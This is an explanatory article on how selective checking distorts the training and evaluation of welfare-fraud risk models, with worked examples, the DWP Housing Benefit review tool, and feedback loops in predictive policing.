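A tip-off can break the independence condition. Suppose 1,000 claims have identical records, and neighbours report 50 of the claimants for living with an undeclared partner. The agency examines those 50 claims and finds that 20 are wrong. Another 19 are wrong among the 950 it doesn't examine. A model trained on the examined claims estimates a 40% error rate for claims with these features, but the true rate is 3.9%. Since the tip-off isn't among the features, the model gives the same high score to the 950 unreported claims.

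This could also bias a model against a group. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of an agency where anonymous tips uncover more fraud than other kinds of checks, and where tips are more often about women. A model trained on the results would associate women with fraud because of how the agency selected them.

A caseworker who opens a claim because the claimant sounded evasive on the phone has the same effect, unless the hunch is no better than picking claims at random. Skilled caseworkers can therefore produce more misleading labels than unskilled ones if the training data leave out what the caseworkers noticed.

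Researchers call such missing facts unobservables, and a developer can create one by removing a feature to make a model fairer. Suppose the old model used nationality and the new one leaves it out. Nationality still influenced which claims the agency examined. If it is also related to the error rate, even indirectly, selection is no longer independent of the outcome given the remaining features.

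Positivity fails when an agency never examines a certain kind of claim. Suppose it has never checked anyone over 60, and among the people it did check, the error rate falls steadily from 10% at age 25 to 3% at age 60. The next model will still score a 65-year-old. A model that fits a straight line will extend the trend and predict 2%, while one built from decision trees will probably reuse the 3% for 60-year-olds. If people over 60 often forget to report a pension, the real rate might be 12%, and the training data would not show it. Rotterdam came close to this with a welfare model whose training data included only 52 people under 27.

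De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for the problem in data from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the data include later out-of-home placements only for those reports. They trained one model to predict the workers' decisions and another to predict placement, and compared the two on reports that workers would almost certainly have turned away. A high placement score for one of these reports would mean that either the workers or the placement model was wrong.

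In the real data the scores were fairly low, which is reassuring, although workers dismissed few kinds of report so consistently. The researchers also ran a partly simulated version in which the workers were right to dismiss such reports. In that version, the placement model did badly on the dismissed reports, and testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal the failure.

When a model alone selects cases using a cut-off score, two claims with the same features get the same score, so the agency examines both or neither. Independence then holds automatically for any new model that uses the same features, but positivity fails for every claim below the cut-off. Letting officials add cases on their own judgment brings in some claims from below the cut-off, but selection then depends on unobservables again. Adding cases at random avoids both problems.

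### How welfare differs from bail

Lakkaraju and colleagues' main example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a process in which the judge can set an amount that the defendant then pays or does not pay, so release may also depend on the defendant's money.

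Courts mostly observe outcomes for people whom a judge considered safe enough to release. If judges notice signs of danger that are missing from the file, released defendants are safer than detained ones with the same file, and a model trained on the released group will underestimate the risk that detained defendants pose. Benefits agencies tend to have the opposite problem, because they mostly observe outcomes for people whom a model or an official considered suspicious. If officials notice signs of fraud that are missing from the record, the claims they examine are more likely to be fraudulent than unexamined claims with the same features, and the model will overestimate the risk of fraud in the unexamined ones.

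The gap is also much easier to fill in welfare. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court, and the only way to learn about similar people is to release some of them. An unexamined benefit claim is already right or wrong, and the agency can usually find out by examining it. This costs money and burdens the claimant, but it doesn't require releasing someone a judge thought dangerous. Medical testing is a closer parallel to welfare than bail is, because a test also reveals something that is already true. The Allegheny hotline falls in between. The county selects suspicious cases, as a benefits agency does, but a placement lies in the future and depends partly on what the county does next.

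The parallel with testing is limited, however, because a benefits check can produce the outcome it records. For example, a claimant can fail to answer a letter from the agency only if the agency sends one as part of the check.

### What a "positive" may mean

The calculations so far assume that caseworkers make no mistakes. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "outcome measurement error" for a systematic gap between what an organisation wants to know and what it records, and treats it separately from selective labels. An agency that examined every claim would have no selective labels but could still record the wrong outcomes.

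The DWP publishes rules for coding the claims in its annual random sample. It uses the resulting codes for official statistics, not to train its models, but any agency that labels benefit claims has to deal with the same situations. According to the DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), an overpayment counts as fraud if the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information or failed to report a change, the claimant could reasonably be expected to know that it mattered, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without evidence or suspicion of intent, it is claimant error. If the department caused the mistake, it is official error. Suspicion of intent is therefore enough for the fraud category, without the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a conviction requires.

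Claimants who do not reply can also be counted as fraud cases. If someone stops engaging after the first contact, or does not send the evidence requested, the department suspends the payment, ends the claim and assumes fraud. It looks at missing-evidence cases again after four months. Until recently, when a Universal Credit claimant claimed again, the department restored the payment without further checks, so it did not remove the assumed fraud. It now checks returning claimants and removes the assumed fraud if they provide the evidence. This change alone reduced the estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024–25 by £130 million.

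The department assumes fraud because someone with undeclared earnings has good cause not to send in bank statements, and it thinks it catches much of this hidden income through people who fail to produce them. But a person who was ill or never saw the letter gets the same code. The category may be growing, since a UK Parliament committee report found that claimants were increasingly failing to engage with the exercise.

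Suppose that the 300 flagged claims recorded as wrong in the example consist of 60 frauds, 150 honest mistakes, 50 claims with a missing document and 40 whose claimants did not reply. The hit rate then depends on the positive class:

| Positive class | Positives among 1,000 flagged claims | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud only | 60 | 6% |
| Fraud, plus claimants who did not reply | 100 | 10% |
| Anything recorded as wrong | 300 | 30% |

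The choice of definition affects what the model learns to detect and how good it appears. With the middle definition, four in ten positives are people who did not answer, so the model will partly learn to predict who tends not to answer official letters, perhaps because they move often or read the language poorly. With the broadest definition, half of the positives are honest mistakes, so calling the result a fraud score would be misleading. Rotterdam similarly put deliberate and unintended breaches under one "fraud" label.

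Some labels record only a suspicion. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, sorted applications into those worthy and not worthy of investigation, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

A flag can also bias the labels if reviewers lean towards confirming it. Suppose they resolve doubtful cases against the claimant and record 10% of the 700 correct flagged claims as wrong. The database then contains 370 positives, and 70 of them, nearly one in five, are there partly because the model flagged them. If the developers also count unflagged claims as "no fraud", the next model will learn to associate fraud with the features that led the old model to flag those 70 claims. The DWP's practice of hiding flags from caseworkers should reduce this effect.

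### How the positive class changed the results at Fremtind

Goldar and colleagues tested the choice of positive class. They had 148 laundering claims, 1,582 fraud claims, 1,800 "fraud investigation" claims and about 2.5 million claims that nobody had investigated. They trained the same type of model in three ways: to find laundering only, to find all three kinds of investigated claim as a single class, and to treat each kind as a separate class. They then tested how well each version found laundering.

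Their measure is a weighted average of recall when staff review the top 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, with recall at 4% counted twice. Picking claims at random would score 4%. They trained on earlier claims and tested on later ones, in four successive periods.

| Positive class | Average of four periods | First period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering only | 53.2% | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| All investigated claims together | 64.8% | 57.3% | 66.8% |
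| Three separate classes | 57.8% | 47.0% | 68.1% |

On average, models trained on the broad class found nearly 12 percentage points more laundering than those trained on the narrow one. Goldar and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of examples, since fraud and laundering share features. The results by period fit that explanation. The first laundering-only model was trained on 32 laundering claims and the last on 119, by which time the gap had almost closed. Each test period contained only 29 laundering claims, so the differences in the last column amount to less than one claim.

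The extra examples were weaker evidence, however. About half of the broad class consists of claims that investigators still found suspicious but lacked the evidence to take to the police. Fremtind's staff also used the code for these claims, "fraud investigation", more and more often. The data for training the first model had 648 claims coded "fraud" and 181 coded "fraud investigation", while the last test period had 323 and 541. The same kind of claim may therefore have received different labels in different years. The laundering labels are uncertain too, because a search of public court records found no prosecution for laundering in any of the reported cases.

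Every laundering claim in the test had first gone through a fraud investigation, and every claim that nobody investigated counted as legitimate. A model could therefore score well partly by learning which claims Fremtind's staff tend to investigate. The 64.8% is a share of the laundering they had already found. An insurer may accept these limits in a tool that only suggests which claims to examine. A benefits agency that copied the broad class would select people for checks partly because they resemble earlier claimants it suspected but had too little evidence to report.

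## Why a model looks more accurate than it is when only flagged cases are checked

A benefits agency that evaluates a model on its own files can, like Fremtind, credit the model only with errors that someone has found. The result depends heavily on how the agency treats unreviewed claims in the evaluation.

### Counting unopened claims as correct

In the 100,000-claim example, the agency knows about the 300 wrong claims the model flagged but not about the 1,700 it missed. Suppose the agency counts every unflagged claim as correct.

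| | According to the agency's files | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
| Recall | 300 ÷ 300 = 100% | 300 ÷ 2,000 = 15% |
| Accuracy | (300 + 99,000) ÷ 100,000 = 99.3% | (300 + 97,300) ÷ 100,000 = 97.6% |

The 100% recall is not evidence that the model is good, because the files contain only the wrong claims that the model flagged. An agency that picked 1,000 claims at random would find about 20 wrong ones and could also report 100% recall, even though its true recall would be 1%.

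Apparent accuracy is hardly more informative. When unflagged claims count as correct, the only mistakes left to count are the flagged claims that turn out to be right:

apparent accuracy = 1 − share flagged × (1 − hit rate)

Here, apparent accuracy is 1 − 1% × 70% = 99.3%. Drawing claims at random from a hat would give 99.0%. If the agency drew only 100 claims this way, apparent accuracy would rise to 99.9%, because checking fewer claims gives the agency fewer chances to discover its mistakes.

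Even if the agency could measure the model's true accuracy, the figure would not help much. The model finds 15 times as many wrong claims as random selection does, but its accuracy is 97.6%, compared with about 97.0% for random selection. Even a perfect model limited to 1,000 flags would reach only 99%.

A fair test can also overstate a model's hit rate when the base rate is low. Suppose a supplier tests a model on 1,000 wrong claims and 1,000 right ones. The model flags 900 of the wrong claims and 100 of the right ones, so its accuracy and its hit rate are both 90%. If it performs just as well on the agency's 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong, it flags 1,800 wrong claims and 9,800 right ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, but its hit rate drops to 15.5%. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, list "AI performance claims that collapse under prevalence analysis"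 among four patterns in their evaluations of AI systems in the Global South. Prevalence is the medical term for the base rate.

### What the flagged cases reveal

The agency can calculate the hit rate from flagged cases alone, as long as its reviewers record the right outcomes. It can also closely estimate the false-positive rate, the share of all correct claims that the model flags. The true rate is 700 out of 98,000, or 0.71%. If the agency counts every unopened claim as correct, it gets 700 out of 99,700, or 0.70%. Even if 10,000 of the unopened claims were wrong, the rate would be 0.78%.

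Recall is far less certain. It would be 37.5% if the unopened claims contained 500 errors and 5.7% if they contained 5,000. The false-negative rate, the share of wrong claims that the model misses, is just as uncertain because it equals 100% minus recall.

People sometimes confuse the false-negative rate with the share of unflagged claims that are wrong. In the example, the false-negative rate is 85%, while 1.7% of unflagged claims are wrong. An agency would have to check some unflagged claims to learn the second figure, but it could then truthfully announce that 98.3% of the claims it let through were correct, even though it had missed most of the errors.

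In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) measured how far hit rate and recall can diverge, using 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The model's false-positive rate was below 1% in every group of postings, and most of its apparent false positives were remote jobs that the employer had not recorded as remote. Someone who checked only the flagged postings would have thought the model accurate, but it had missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long ones were for better-paid jobs. Estimating the pay gap between remote and other jobs from these labels would have understated it by nearly 40%.

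Job postings are easier to check than benefit claims, because a reader can settle the question from the text. The result is still relevant, since the errors a benefits model misses may also differ in kind from those it catches.

Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) write in *Argo-Bench*, "Fraud left undetected leaves no label." They avoided this problem by simulating a food-delivery company, so they knew about every fraud and could count the losses from those the company missed. An agency has no complete record of fraud, but it can estimate recall by examining a random sample of unflagged claims. The DWP's statement that its advances model is around three times more effective than random selection is not itself an estimate of recall.

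### When the files make a model look worse

Checking only flagged cases can also make a model look less accurate than it is. This effect is clearest in the AUC, or area under the curve, which developers use to judge how well a model ranks cases. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless model has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

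Suppose the model in the example sorts claims into four bands:

| Score | Claims | Wrong | Share wrong | Examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 400 | 160 | 40% | Yes |
| High | 600 | 140 | 23% | Yes |
| Middle | 19,000 | 1,100 | 5.8% | No |
| Low | 80,000 | 600 | 0.75% | No |

Over all 100,000 claims, the AUC is 0.77. If the agency calculates it from only the 1,000 flagged claims, the AUC is 0.60, and the model looks little better than guesswork. The model rated all the flagged claims as suspicious, so the second figure measures only how well it separates the wrong claims from the correct ones within that group. It leaves out the easy cases, nearly 80,000 correct claims that the model rightly ranked at the bottom. Psychologists call this problem restriction of range, and they face it when they judge an entrance exam by the results of only the students who were admitted on the basis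 of it.

If the agency instead keeps all the claims and counts the unopened ones as correct, the AUC is 0.997. Picking 1,000 claims at random would give an AUC of 0.995 under the same assumption.

The same model and the same 1,000 reviews therefore give an AUC that is far too low or far too high, depending on how the agency handles the missing labels. Dropping unflagged cases usually understates ranking ability, but a model that ranks well near the top and badly everywhere else could look better on its flagged cases than it would on all cases. Accuracy varies in the same two directions. It is 99.3% if the agency counts the unopened claims as correct and 30% on the flagged claims alone, where accuracy equals the hit rate.

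A new model is at a disadvantage if the agency tests it on records of claims that were checked because the old model flagged them. Suppose the old model flagged 1,000 claims, of which 300 were wrong. The new model would also flag 1,000, of which 500 are wrong, but the old model flagged only 200 of these, including 100 of the wrong ones. If the agency counts unopened claims as correct, the new model appears to have a hit rate of 10% and a recall of 33%, compared with 30% and 100% for the old model. The agency would keep the worse model because it would count the 400 errors that only the new model flagged as false alarms.

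Calibration is also harder to judge from the files. A model is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies; for example, about 20% of the claims it scores at 20% should be wrong. Reviews of flagged claims can confirm this above the cut-off but not below it. Suppose the model scores claims in the middle band at 1% when 5.8% of them are wrong. Reviewers don't check those claims, so they won't discover that the score is too low. If the developers count the claims as correct, the recorded error rate in the band is zero, so even 1% appears too high and they may lower a score they should raise.

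### Verification bias and its correction

In medicine, verification bias distorts the assessment of cheap tests. Patients who test positive usually get the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, and most who test negative do not. If researchers judge the test only on patients who had the biopsy, they see most of the disease it found and little of the disease it missed. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983.

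Suppose the agency reviews all 1,000 flagged claims, and officials also open 990 of the 99,000 unflagged ones for reasons unrelated to whether they are wrong. They find 17 errors among the 990. The model flagged 300 of the 317 wrong claims found in total, so its recall seems to be 95%. On correct claims, the bias instead makes the model look worse than it is. It appears to have let through only 973 of 1,673, or 58%, when the true share is 99.3%.

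The correction weights each group back to its real size. Let *F* = 1 mean that the model flagged the claim, with *Y* = 1 for a wrong claim and *S* = 1 for an examined one, as before. Then:

recall = P(*F*=1) × P(*Y*=1 | *F*=1, *S*=1) ÷ [P(*F*=1) × P(*Y*=1 | *F*=1, *S*=1) + P(*F*=0) × P(*Y*=1 | *F*=0, *S*=1)]

The model flagged 1% of claims, and 30% of those contained errors, so it caught errors in 0.3% of all claims. Of the 99% it didn't flag, 1.72% contained errors, which is another 1.7% of all claims. True recall is therefore 0.3% divided by 2.0%, or 15%. Officials opened only one in a hundred unflagged claims, so the 17 errors they found there represent about 1,700.

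This works only if the unflagged claims that officials open are wrong as often as the ones they leave shut (*Y* ⊥ *S* | *F*). If the choice also depends on recorded facts such as a claimant's age, the agency can calculate separately for each age group and add up the estimated errors, but it cannot adjust for a fact that nobody recorded. Suppose officials opened the 990 claims because of tip-offs and found 99 errors. The formula would estimate 9,900 missed errors and a recall of 2.9%, about a fifth of the true value. If officials had opened claims that seemed especially straightforward, the formula would have overstated recall.

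The formula also works only if someone has checked some unflagged claims. Hospitals often biopsy a few patients with negative tests because a doctor is worried about them. Those patients are a poor sample of everyone who tests negative, but a benefits agency that checks only flagged claims has no results at all for unflagged ones.

### Equal hit rates and equal treatment

An agency that wants to show its model is fair may compare hit rates between groups. If 30% of flagged claims are wrong among both men and women, the reasoning goes, the model flags both on equally strong grounds. Economists call this an outcome test. It is attractive because it uses only data the agency already has.

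But a hit rate is an average over everyone flagged, and unequal treatment would show up among the people whom the agency only just decided to check. Suppose the true risks are as follows:

| Risk that the claim is wrong | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 claims, flagged | None |
| 40% | None | 500 claims, flagged |
| 20% | None | 500 claims, flagged |
| 10% | 500 claims, flagged | 500 claims, not flagged |
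| Hit rate | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |

The agency checks people in group A who have a 10% risk but not people in group B with the same risk. The hit rates are equal because group A also contains some very risky claims, which raise its average.

The test can also suggest that an agency treats groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose the agency flags every claim with at least a 20% chance of being a hit. In group A, 500 flagged claims have a 50% chance and 500 have a 20% chance. In group B, 500 have a 30% chance and 500 have a 20% chance. The hit rates are 35% for group A and 25% for group B, so the agency appears to flag group B on weaker evidence even though it uses the same cut-off for both. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the difference comes from claims above the cut-off.

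An agency that keeps its scores can make a better comparison by using only claims just above the cut-off. In the table, the hit rates for these claims are 10% for group A and 20% for group B, which reveals the double standard. However, a small group may have few such claims, and if reviewers are more willing to record an error against one group, that group's hit rate will be too high at the cut-off as well.

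Even a sound comparison at the cut-off leaves out the people whom the model missed. The 100,000 claims could, for example, be split equally between groups A and B, with 500 claims flagged in each group and 150 of those wrong. Every figure the agency holds would then be the same for both groups. But if 150 of the 1,700 missed errors were in group A and 1,550 were in group B, recall would be 50% in group A and about 9% in group B, so a wrong claim in group A would be almost six times as likely to be caught. If many of the errors in group B were underpayments, its members would also be the ones who go without money they are owed.

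Two groups can have the same hit rate and still bear unequal burdens. In the earlier example of random checks, the hit rate was 5% in both groups, although the agency checked one group twice as heavily as the other.

### The Housing Benefit review tool

A British scheme shows how much a hit rate can change between a trial and everyday use. Housing Benefit, which local councils administer, helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Each month, the Department for Work and Pensions scores every claim by the probability of a change in the claimant's circumstances, and it pays councils to fully review the claims with high scores.

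The DWP tested the scores in 2019, when 16 councils reviewed high-risk and medium-risk cases. Its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020) reported that entitlement changed in 64% of the high-risk cases and 22% of the medium-risk ones, and concluded that the model was a good predictor. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that the share for high-risk cases was 37%, 34% and 37% in the following three years, citing figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained from the DWP.

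The pilot shows that the model could distinguish high-risk cases from medium-risk ones, which is a narrower conclusion than the department drew. The reported results have no low-risk or random group, so they do not show what share of all wrong awards the model found (its recall) or how much better it was than chance. If the medium-risk group was three times as large as the high-risk group, it contained slightly more wrong awards. A hand-written rule had a higher hit rate than the model. It selected self-employed claimants whose declared earnings had not changed for over a year, and when councils reviewed those cases in 2019, entitlement changed in 75% of them.

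Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* accuses the DWP of overstating the hit rate to justify a national roll-out. The group gives the pilot figure as 68% and describes it as overpayments, but the DWP's figure is 64% and covers any change in entitlement, including increases. The group's counts of people wrongly flagged also vary, though the fall in the hit rate does not depend on which count is right. It estimates that the tool flagged almost 380,000 people with correct awards over three years, some 200,000 more than expected. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) uses the lower number in its title and puts the cost of pointless checks at about £4.4 million. That sum covers roughly 205,000 reviews at the £21.43 that the DWP paid councils for each one.

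The timing of the drop suggests that a feedback loop did not cause it. The rate had already fallen to 37% in the first year of live use, before a model could have learned from live reviews, and then stayed about the same. A loop that worked through repeated retraining should have taken longer to lower the rate, and would probably have kept lowering it.

It is also unclear whether the tool learns from reviews. It is usually described as rule-based, not machine-learned. That description may be too simple, since the DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers to councils' questions, describes logistic and linear equations that use facts such as age, gender, savings and type of tenancy. However, those equations produce a related score for grading councils, and the scores for individual claims may be calculated differently. The stated purpose of collecting review outcomes is to monitor councils' performance,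 and there is a feedback loop only if the department also uses them to refit the model.

The hit rate may also have been lower than in the pilot because councils worked further down the list. If live reviews mixed the pilot's two groups, a hit rate of 37% would mean that only about 36% of the reviewed cases were high-risk by the pilot's standard. That is a large shift, though the circular does not give the pilot's cut-off. The DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for financial year ending March 2023* (2022) shows that the department always marks the top 400,000 cases while the total number of claims shrinks as people move to Universal Credit, which could lower the average risk of the marked cases each year. However, the hit rate was 37% both in the first live year, when the department asked councils to review about half of the marked cases, and in the third, when it asked them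 to review their full share.

Repeat reviews may have had some effect. The scores don't account for whether a council has just reviewed a claim, so the same claims can be flagged again. A council can review them a second time, when there is less left to find, or skip them and review cases with lower scores. This should matter more in later years than in the first, when most councils had not taken part in the pilot.

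The model estimates whether a claimant's circumstances will change, but a review succeeds only if a change has gone unreported. Claims from people in supported accommodation get high scores because they end two to three times as often as other claims. Councils objected that they already heard about most of these changes from the housing providers, and the DWP let them choose other cases.

The pandemic may also have affected the hit rate. Live reviews began in October 2020, when visits were difficult and only some councils took part. The DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 1/2021* (2021) reported anomalies in the first two months of data, including cancelled reviews that some councils had entered as completed with an unknown outcome. If such entries stayed in the total, they lowered the hit rate for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. A review also counts as successful if the council ended the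 claim because the claimant did not reply, so the rate depends partly on how strictly councils treated a failure to reply. Councils may well have been more lenient during lockdowns, but that would not explain why the rate was no higher in the third year than in the first.

The cause of the initial drop must have been present from the start, so differences between the pilot and the national list, or between the 16 councils and the rest, are better explanations than a shrinking caseload or repeat reviews. The hit rates aren't enough to identify the cause. If councils had kept reviewing some medium-risk cases, the DWP could have checked whether the hit rate for those cases had also fallen. A drop from 22% to about 13% would have suggested that errors had become rarer everywhere and that the model still ranked claims about as well as before.

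The DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025) has since dropped the requirement that councils review cases in order of score. The DWP funded 368,104 reviews, intended to cover nearly all pension-age claimants whose entitlement does not come automatically with another benefit. It explained that few working-age claims were left. The DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) keeps the same approach.

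If councils review everyone in a group and each claim still has a score, the DWP could get the data that the pilot lacked. It could count the errors among low-scoring claims and work out the model's recall for that group. However, it would have to match the outcomes to the original scores, because it tells councils to record all these reviews as high-risk referrals, even when they chose the case for another reason.

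## When retraining on past investigations entrenches a bias

An agency that checks only flagged cases has little besides the results of those checks to train its next model on. If the current model sends too many checks to one group, retraining may worsen, preserve or correct the imbalance, depending on how the agency uses the results. It can send checks to the groups where it has found the most wrong claims in total, or the most per check. People often call both a feedback loop, but they fail in different ways. Under the first rule, extra checks find more wrong claims, which then seem to justify the extra checks. The second rule avoids that mistake, but if the first few checks of a group happen to find few wrong claims, the agency may stop checking that group for good.

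### Checks that follow the number of past finds

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the first rule with an urn model from probability theory. The paper's example was police patrols in two neighbourhoods, but the model works the same way for two groups of claimants.

Suppose an urn holds a red ball for each wrong claim found so far in group A and a black ball for each one found in group B. To decide whom to check next, a reviewer draws a ball at random and puts it back, then checks a claim from group A if the ball is red or group B if it is black. The reviewer adds another ball of the same colour only if the claim is wrong.

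Suppose 10% of claims are wrong in both groups, but the urn starts with 12 red balls and 8 black ones, perhaps because the agency used to check group A more. The next check goes to group A with a probability of 60%. Most checks find nothing and leave the urn unchanged. When a check does find a wrong claim, there is a 60% chance that the claim is in group A, which raises A's share of the balls to 13/21, and a 40% chance that it is in group B, which lowers A's share to 12/21. On average, A's share is then

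0.6 × 13/21 + 0.4 × 12/21 = 60%

The same calculation applies after every find, so the expected share of checks stays at 60% for as long as the agency continues. Nothing in the process returns the share to 50%, even though the groups are equally likely to be wrong.

An agency's long-run share of checks on group A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 12 and 8 balls, the mean is 60%, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, and there is an 18% chance that group B ends up with more checks than group A. With 120 and 80, the mean is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only 3.5 points. A longer record of unequal checking therefore makes the inequality more likely to last.

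The agency could detect the mistake from its own files, because the hit rate would be about 10% in both groups. But the urn model does not account for the number of checks, and neither does a model whose developers label unexamined claims "no fraud".

When the true rates differ, the urn model eventually sends every check to the group with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two areas, A and B, with crime rates of 10% and 11%. They think each area should receive patrols in proportion to its share of the crime, which would give B 52.4% of the patrols, but B's share tends to 100%.

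This result describes the very long run. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and chance variation averages out, B's share reaches 60% after about 1,400 finds but takes more than 300 billion to reach 90%. With true rates of 5% and 10%, it would reach 90% after about 900 finds. A runaway loop is therefore a realistic worry where the groups' true rates differ a lot, but the starting counts and early luck matter far more where the rates differ only slightly.

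The correction is to discount finds from the group that gets more checks. After each find, the agency draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other colour. When A's share is 60%, the agency keeps 40% of its finds in A and 60% of its finds in B. If both true rates are 10%, the chance that a check adds a ball is then the same for each colour:

- red: 60% × 10% × 40% = 2.4%
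- black: 40% × 10% × 60% = 2.4%

The share now drifts towards 50%. With true rates of 10% and 11%, it settles at a split proportional to those rates. Survey statisticians get the same effect by weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. One pair of neighbourhoods started with 609 and 7 recorded incidents, although the first should have received only 61% of patrols based on estimated drug use. It received all of them under the ordinary urn model and about 61% under the corrected one. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. It also requires an agency to make some checks in every group, because reweighting only works on cases the agency has found.

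Reports from the public also weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer was there. If reports follow the true rates and count as much as officers' own discoveries, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of checks in the 10% and 11% example. The proportional share is 52.4%, so a small error remains. Benefits agencies get tip-offs, but these are unlikely to follow the true rates so closely, since they depend on who has suspicious neighbours.

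### Simulations and a trial in policing

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) had already simulated a loop of this kind with Oakland's police records. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells forecasting software to police departments. The algorithm uses recently recorded crimes to predict the next day's crime in each square of a city grid. To estimate where people used drugs, they combined a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, but estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

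"To Predict and Serve?" first simulates a predictive policing algorithm for every day of 2011 without letting patrols affect the data. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from a pattern already in the records, not from a feedback loop. A second simulation raises recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sends patrols and includes the extra crimes in later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the areas it had targeted.

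The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size. PredPol also objected to the choice of crime. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it did not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative data would become unrepresentative once patrols added the crimes they found. That is correct, but the effect should be weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

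The loop can arise without sophisticated software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops both in predictive systems and in traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. The predictive systems were more accurate and less biased on average over the period, but their bias grew faster. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland, so it seems the starting data can determine which group a loop affects.

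Random clusters in the data may be enough to start a loop. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 simulation in which Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol on crimes spread evenly at random. Hotspots appeared within 48 days, but not when the researchers removed the feedback. Police could patrol only ten regions at a time, so limited staff may also have contributed.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses the best field evidence, a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst chose the target areas on officers' maps, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts',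 but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

The trial is reassuring about one algorithm using crimes that victims mostly report, but it did not test for feedback loops. The algorithm and the analysts presumably drew on the same crime records, so any distortion in those records would have affected both. If their maps were biased in the same way, comparing them would not reveal it. A loop also builds up over months, while the trial switched between the two methods from day to day.

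### Checks that follow the estimated rate

An agency that divides finds by checks avoids the urn's mistake, but it can still go wrong. Suppose again that the true rate is 10% in both groups. The agency checks 100 claims in each and, by chance, finds 12 wrong in A and 8 in B. From then on, it sends every check to the group with the higher estimated rate. If later checks turn out as expected, the estimates develop like this:

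| Further checks, all in group A | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 8% |
| 100 | 11% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 8% |

Group A's estimate settles near its true value, which narrows the gap between the groups from four points to two. But the agency now checks only group A, although its members are no more likely to be wrong than group B's, so B's estimate stays at 8%.

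The agency would return to B only if an unlucky run of checks in A lowered A's estimate to 8%. The chance of this ever happening is about 13% if the agency recalculates after every check, and below 1% if it recalculates after every 1,000 checks. The agency also has little reason to notice the problem, since it finds 10 wrong claims per 100 checks in A and would find the same number in B.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. When people collect more data on whichever option has done best so far, the recorded average for each option tends to be too low. If an option starts with a lucky streak, people collect more data on it, which brings its average back down. If an option starts badly, they collect less, so its average tends to stay low.

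Using past results to choose which group to check next can bias the recorded rates after as few as three checks. Suppose 10% of claims in each of two groups, A and B, have a problem. An agency checks one claim from each group, then takes a third from the group where it has found more problems, or from A if they are tied. Over many repetitions, the recorded problem rate averages 9.55% for A and 5.95% for B.

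In fraud detection, this means that the agency tends to correct its overestimates of a group's risk but not its underestimates. If it overestimates the risk, it checks the group and finds less fraud than it expected. If it underestimates the risk, it doesn't check the group, so it doesn't discover the mistake. In the example, group A gets all the checks because the agency underestimates the risk in group B.

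Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) explain in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* that lending works the opposite way to benefits investigations. A bank observes repayment only for people who received a loan. If it overestimates the risk of lending to a group, it lends to fewer of its members and learns less about them, so the overestimate can persist. Findings about feedback loops in lending therefore do not carry over directly to benefits.

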